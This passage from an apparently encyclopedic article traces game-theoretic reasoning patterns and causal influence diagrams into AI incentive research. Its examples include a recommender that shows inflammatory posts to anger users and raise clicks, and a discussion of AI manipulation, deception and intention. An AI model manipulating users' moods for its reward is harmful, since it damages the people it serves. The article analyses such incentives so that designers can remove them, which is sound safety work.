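
Some cells may cover very few observations. The 605 for advised principals and the 140 for the unadvised goal-lovers they faced are exactly what the two players earn when the principal gives two chips and the worker stops one step short of the goal. It is also hard to see how 605 could be an average over both types of worker, because a principal facing chip-lovers who average 100 points can average at most 325. The experiment gives some evidence that advice helped in certain roles, especially the principal's, but it does not show that advice always helps.

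### Looking for confederates

In 2011 Antos and Pfeffer extended the patterns to Bayesian games, where players have private information or are uncertain which game they are playing. They dropped the usual assumption that all the players' beliefs come from one shared probability distribution. They drew a game as a set of linked blocks, each containing a model of the world and a set of beliefs, and showed that every decision an agent has reason to think about is still part of a pattern.

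Their example is an intelligence agency whose officers gather information, summarize it and pass it to their superiors. Either no officers or exactly two are working together to subvert the agency. A loyal officer wants to know which pairs to fear most, and which are most likely to be responsible if a false report turns up at a particular point.

Antos and Pfeffer look for officers whose decisions involve manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying, and consider them more likely to be confederates. The usual method would be to compute all the equilibria and compare each with what the officers did. The patterns also indicate which information a suspected officer might falsify. This analysis doesn't require exact payoffs, although an analyst who has them can estimate how much a particular lie would be worth.

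The patterns identify officers who could profit from a lie if they were confederates, but the graph provides no information about how likely an officer is to be disloyal.

Antos (2011), in *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, gives a simpler example of the same kind of question, asking whether one player would want to lie to another. He writes that the analysis can answer this without restrictive assumptions about the players' rationality. But Pfeffer and Gal's original theorem does restrict players' behavior, because it assumes they use WD strategies. A search for patterns could miss an officer who falsifies reports out of habit, with nothing to gain.

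## 2019 to 2026: use in the analysis of AI agents' incentives

Antos and Pfeffer used game diagrams to help people make decisions. From 2019, researchers, mostly at DeepMind and Oxford, used similar diagrams to predict what AI systems would do. A developer who trains a system to maximize an objective has set it a decision problem. The developer can draw that problem as a graph and use it to look for behavior that the objective rewards but nobody wanted.

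Research on AI agents' incentives has used causal influence diagrams, in which each arrow means that one variable causes another. An ordinary influence diagram only has to represent the probabilities correctly. A causal one also shows what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, and that the effects would spread only forwards along the arrows.

### Four incentives

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) first asked which variables an agent would gain by observing and which it would gain by controlling. In one of their examples, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps. The system has an incentive to observe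 the activity, and the step count is a useful proxy. The distance estimate is useless once the system has the step count, because the step count blocks every path from the estimate to fitness.

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyzed these two incentives under their older names, value of information and value of control, and added two more. All four have graphical tests. Three of the tests use d-separation to find useless observations, much as Antos and Pfeffer's 2008 algorithm does, then delete the information edges from those observations to produce a trimmed graph.

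| Incentive concerning a variable X | Meaning | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can get | X is not downstream of the decision, and would be a useful observation if the agent could see it |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X would sometimes change the decision | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
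| Value of control | Choosing how X behaves would raise the best expected utility the agent can get | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on X makes a difference to expected utility | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node |

No test that uses only the graph can improve on these, because if a variable fails, no choice of parameters creates the incentive, and if it passes, at least one choice does. Like the four reasoning patterns, the tests do not measure how strong a reason is.

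A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information. Suppose a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Assume that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects later grades, and gender affects neither. Observing race would not improve the model's predictions, since the school is already an input. But race has a response incentive, because every optimal policy uses the school and so responds indirectly to race. If the university hides the school from the model, the response incentive disappears and race acquires value of information. The model would then use race if it had access to it.

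### A recommender and its user

An instrumental control incentive is the most relevant of the four to worries about manipulation. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts to maximize clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

Suppose the user starts out calm. A calm user clicks on calm posts with probability 0.5 and inflammatory ones with probability 0.4. Inflammatory posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on anything with probability 0.8. The recommender therefore does best by posting inflammatory material.

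The formal test for an instrumental control incentive asks whether, for some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes, and $X_d$ is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen $d$. In this example, X is the user's mood and $d$ is showing calm posts. The left side describes a hypothetical in which the user sees inflammatory posts but stays as calm as if the posts had been calm. The click probability would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's mood. It also has value of control over the user's original opinions, but no instrumental control incentive on them, because its posts cannot change them.

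Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The prediction has to describe the original user. A developer might get this by training a separate model on how people respond to each post when it is shown on its own. In the example, the recommender would then choose calm posts, with a predicted click probability of 0.5. No path leads from the user's changed mood to the new reward, so the incentive to control that mood is gone.

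The redesigned recommender may still influence the user. If the original user would click on inflammatory posts with probability 0.6, the recommender still shows them, and the user still gets angry. The anger is now a side effect that doesn't increase the system's reward, and the concept of an instrumental control incentive doesn't cover side effects.

The four reasoning patterns are less informative about this graph. Because the user's reaction is a chance node, the recommender's only pattern is direct effect, both before and after the redesign. A reasoning pattern explains why the agent cares about its *decision*, while an incentive identifies a *variable* that the agent gains from observing, responding to or influencing. A direct effect is the same pattern whether or not it runs through the user's mood.

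The patterns become more useful if the user is also an agent, with a decision about whether to click. Everitt and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. The same influence could then take three forms:

- It is manipulation if the posts change what clicking is worth to the user. Suppose reading a post costs the user 1 in time and gives 0.8 in enjoyment to a calm user but 1.5 to an angry one. Making the user angry turns a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.5. Finding the user a better post would be manipulation too.
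- It is signaling if the recommender knows a post's quality and labels it "worth reading" accordingly. This requires the recommender to care about quality, perhaps because users' ratings affect its reward. A recommender that cared only about clicks would put the label on everything.
- It is revealing-denying if the recommender decides whether to display a fact-check. It does not need to know whether the post is accurate, only whether a fact-check is likely to attract or discourage clicks.

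An analyst can turn the user back into a chance node by fixing the user's decision rule. All three patterns then become direct effects, and the tests for incentives apply again. This is reasonable if users will keep behaving as they do now, but misleading if they would adapt, for instance by ignoring a label that appears on every post.

### From one agent to several

The 2019 paper announced a second part that would extend its tests to several decisions and agents, but the 2021 tests still covered only one decision. Meanwhile, some of the same researchers went back to multi-agent diagrams and found Pfeffer and Gal's patterns there.

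In their 2021 work on equilibria, Hammond and colleagues summarized the four patterns and implemented them in software. They suggested studying which patterns arise in stricter kinds of equilibrium, such as those that exclude threats an agent would never carry out. In *PyCID* (2021), Fox, Everitt and colleagues described the software, a Python library that can test for both incentives and reasoning patterns. They called the patterns "a related concept" and listed incentives in multi-agent games as future work.

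In 2023, Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which are MAIDs whose arrows represent causal relationships. An analyst can use one to predict the effects of an intervention, but must specify whether the agents learn of it before they choose their strategies.

Their case study concerns British home insurance, where firms offered new customers low prices and charged more on renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed banning the practice and expected customers to benefit on average. In a simplified model based on data from 2013 to 2018, two firms charge new customers £206 and renewing ones £244. Under the ban, one firm charges everyone £288 and the other £250, because many customers will not switch. The average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also eliminates the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and customers gain £20. The case study does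 not use the reasoning patterns, but an insurer's price is manipulation in the 2007 sense because it changes what switching is worth.

The same paper calls extending incentives to several agents an important but difficult next step. One obstacle is that information can hurt the agent who receives it. Suppose an owner and a buyer can trade a car for 60. The car is equally likely to be good, worth 100 to the owner and 130 to the buyer, or bad, worth nothing to either. If neither knows the car's quality, they trade, because the car is worth 50 to the owner on average and 65 to the buyer. But if the buyer knows that the owner has learned the quality, the buyer expects the owner to sell only a bad car and refuses to trade. The owner's expected utility falls from 60 to 50. Ignoring the information, as a single decision-maker could, would not help the owner, because the buyer would still know that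 the owner has it.

### A robot that watches

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a proposal for making AI systems serve human goals. A human and a robot share a payoff, but only the human knows the goal, so the robot learns about it by watching the human act. Hammond and colleagues draw a three-step version as a MAID and examine the robot's final decision, treating the earlier decisions as fixed. They find a response incentive on the human's goal, because a path runs from the goal through the human's action to the robot's decision. They also find an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world, which the robot has to change to help the human.

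They do not apply the four patterns, but a smaller version of the example shows how the patterns fit. The goal G is tea or coffee with equal probability. The human knows G and puts out a cup or a mug, which does not directly affect the payoff. The robot sees which one the human put out and makes tea or coffee. Both get 1 if the drink matches G and 0 otherwise.

If the robot ignores the human, it is right half the time, so both have an expected utility of 0.5. If the human puts out a cup for tea and a mug for coffee, and the robot understands, both get 1. The human's decision $D_H$ satisfies every condition for signaling:

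- The robot observes it, along the edge $D_H$ → $D_R$.
- The robot's decision $D_R$ affects the human's utility.
- The back-door path $D_H$ ← G → $U_R$ is open, because the robot observes nothing else.
- The goal affects the human's utility directly, as well as through the human's signal.

No other pattern is present, because the choice of vessel can affect either utility only through the robot's decision, and the graph contains no collider through which the human could reveal anything else.

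Like the investment game, this game has an equilibrium in which the robot ignores the signal. Even if the robot uses the signal, the game does not determine whether a cup means tea or coffee. If the human follows one convention and the robot the other, the robot always makes the wrong drink, which is worse than guessing.

If the human does not know the goal, the diagram has no edge from G to $D_H$ and therefore no signaling pattern. The human has nothing to tell the robot, and each has an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose the drink is for a guest, and the human decides whether the robot hears the guest's order. This decision follows the revealing-denying pattern. Letting the robot hear the order raises the expected utility to 1, or to 0.8 if the robot mishears one order in five.

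In the three-step version, the human's first action also changes the state of the world, so it directly affects the shared reward. The action is manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense as well, because it changes the value of the robot's later options, as when a human fills the kettle before the robot makes tea.

### Manipulation and deception

In AI safety, "manipulation" usually means influence that is deceptive or harmful, or that bypasses a person's judgment. The kettle and an openly offered subsidy don't fit that definition. A lie, however, may not be manipulation in the 2007 sense. If a recommender falsely tells a user that a post is accurate, the relevant pattern is signaling, and a true statement would involve the same paths.

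Fox blurs this distinction in his 2024 thesis by listing deception alongside manipulation and signaling as a reasoning pattern. Deception is not one of Pfeffer and Gal's four patterns, and an analyst cannot identify it from the graph alone, which doesn't show whether one agent ended up with a false belief or whether the other intended that.

Causal games can define intention. Hammond and colleagues adapt a definition from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which asks whether the agent would still need its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. More precisely, an agent intends an outcome of its action if three conditions hold:

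1. The outcome belongs to a minimal set of results whose guarantee would make some alternative action at least as good.
2. The outcome can actually follow from the action.
3. No other outcome that could follow would be better for the agent.

The recommender rewarded for real clicks intends to make the user angry. If the user were going to be angry anyway, calm posts would also get clicks with probability 0.8, so the recommender would not need inflammatory ones. The redesigned recommender can have the same effect on the user, but it doesn't intend the anger, because guaranteeing it would not make calm posts any more rewarding.

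Even intentionally making the user angry is not necessarily deceptive, since the user may not believe anything false. To call it harmful, an analyst needs a baseline, such as how the user would have felt without the recommendations. The user's own payoff may not provide one, because the angry user in the earlier example gained 0.5 from clicking.

Equilibrium analysis is also limited here because it assumes that each agent responds to the others' actual strategies. An agent can still be wrong in a particular case, as when an employer pays a high price to a bad worker who has been "milking" a good reputation, but the employer knows how often that happens and allows for it. Many worries about AI deception concern people who misunderstand how a system behaves. Analyzing those cases requires a model that can represent mistaken beliefs about strategies, such as Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence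 diagrams.

### Use up to 2026

In *From inference to influence*, Vonk (2026) applies causal games to military deterrence. The chapter on causal game theory does not use the four patterns, although they help to explain one of its examples.

A country's capabilities are strong or weak with equal probability. The country sends its adversary an explicit or a vague warning, and the adversary decides whether to attack. In the equilibrium Vonk examines, the country sends an explicit warning only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the country is weak. The country's expected utility is 1 when it sends an explicit warning, but 0 if its allies force it to send one every time.

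The difference arises because the adversary can see the country's capabilities and ignores the warning. Seeing the capabilities blocks the only path that could support signaling, and none of the other patterns is present. By Pfeffer and Gal's theorem, the country therefore has no reason to care which warning it sends, as long as everyone plays WD strategies. Its average utility without interference is also 0, so forcing the warning doesn't change that utility.

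With Vonk's payoffs, the country would do better to hide its capabilities. An adversary who could not tell whether the country was strong or weak would expect −499.5 from attacking and −1 from holding back, and so would never attack. The country would then get 1 every time. A decision about whether to hide its capabilities would fit the revealing-denying pattern.

Vonk also discusses causal Bayesian games, in which agents may be uncertain which causal graph is correct and hold private beliefs about it. Antos and Pfeffer's 2011 extension of the patterns dealt with similar uncertainty. But Vonk's version excludes any causal path from one agent's decision to another's. Manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying between agents all need such a path, so the only pattern that can still occur between agents is direct effect.

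Version 0.8.2 of the Causal Incentives project's software *PyCID*, the current release in December 2026, still includes the four reasoning patterns, but development has largely stopped. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms lists no proposed code changes to *pycid* in the preceding year and 41 downloads in the preceding month. No published study appears to apply the four patterns to a real AI system.
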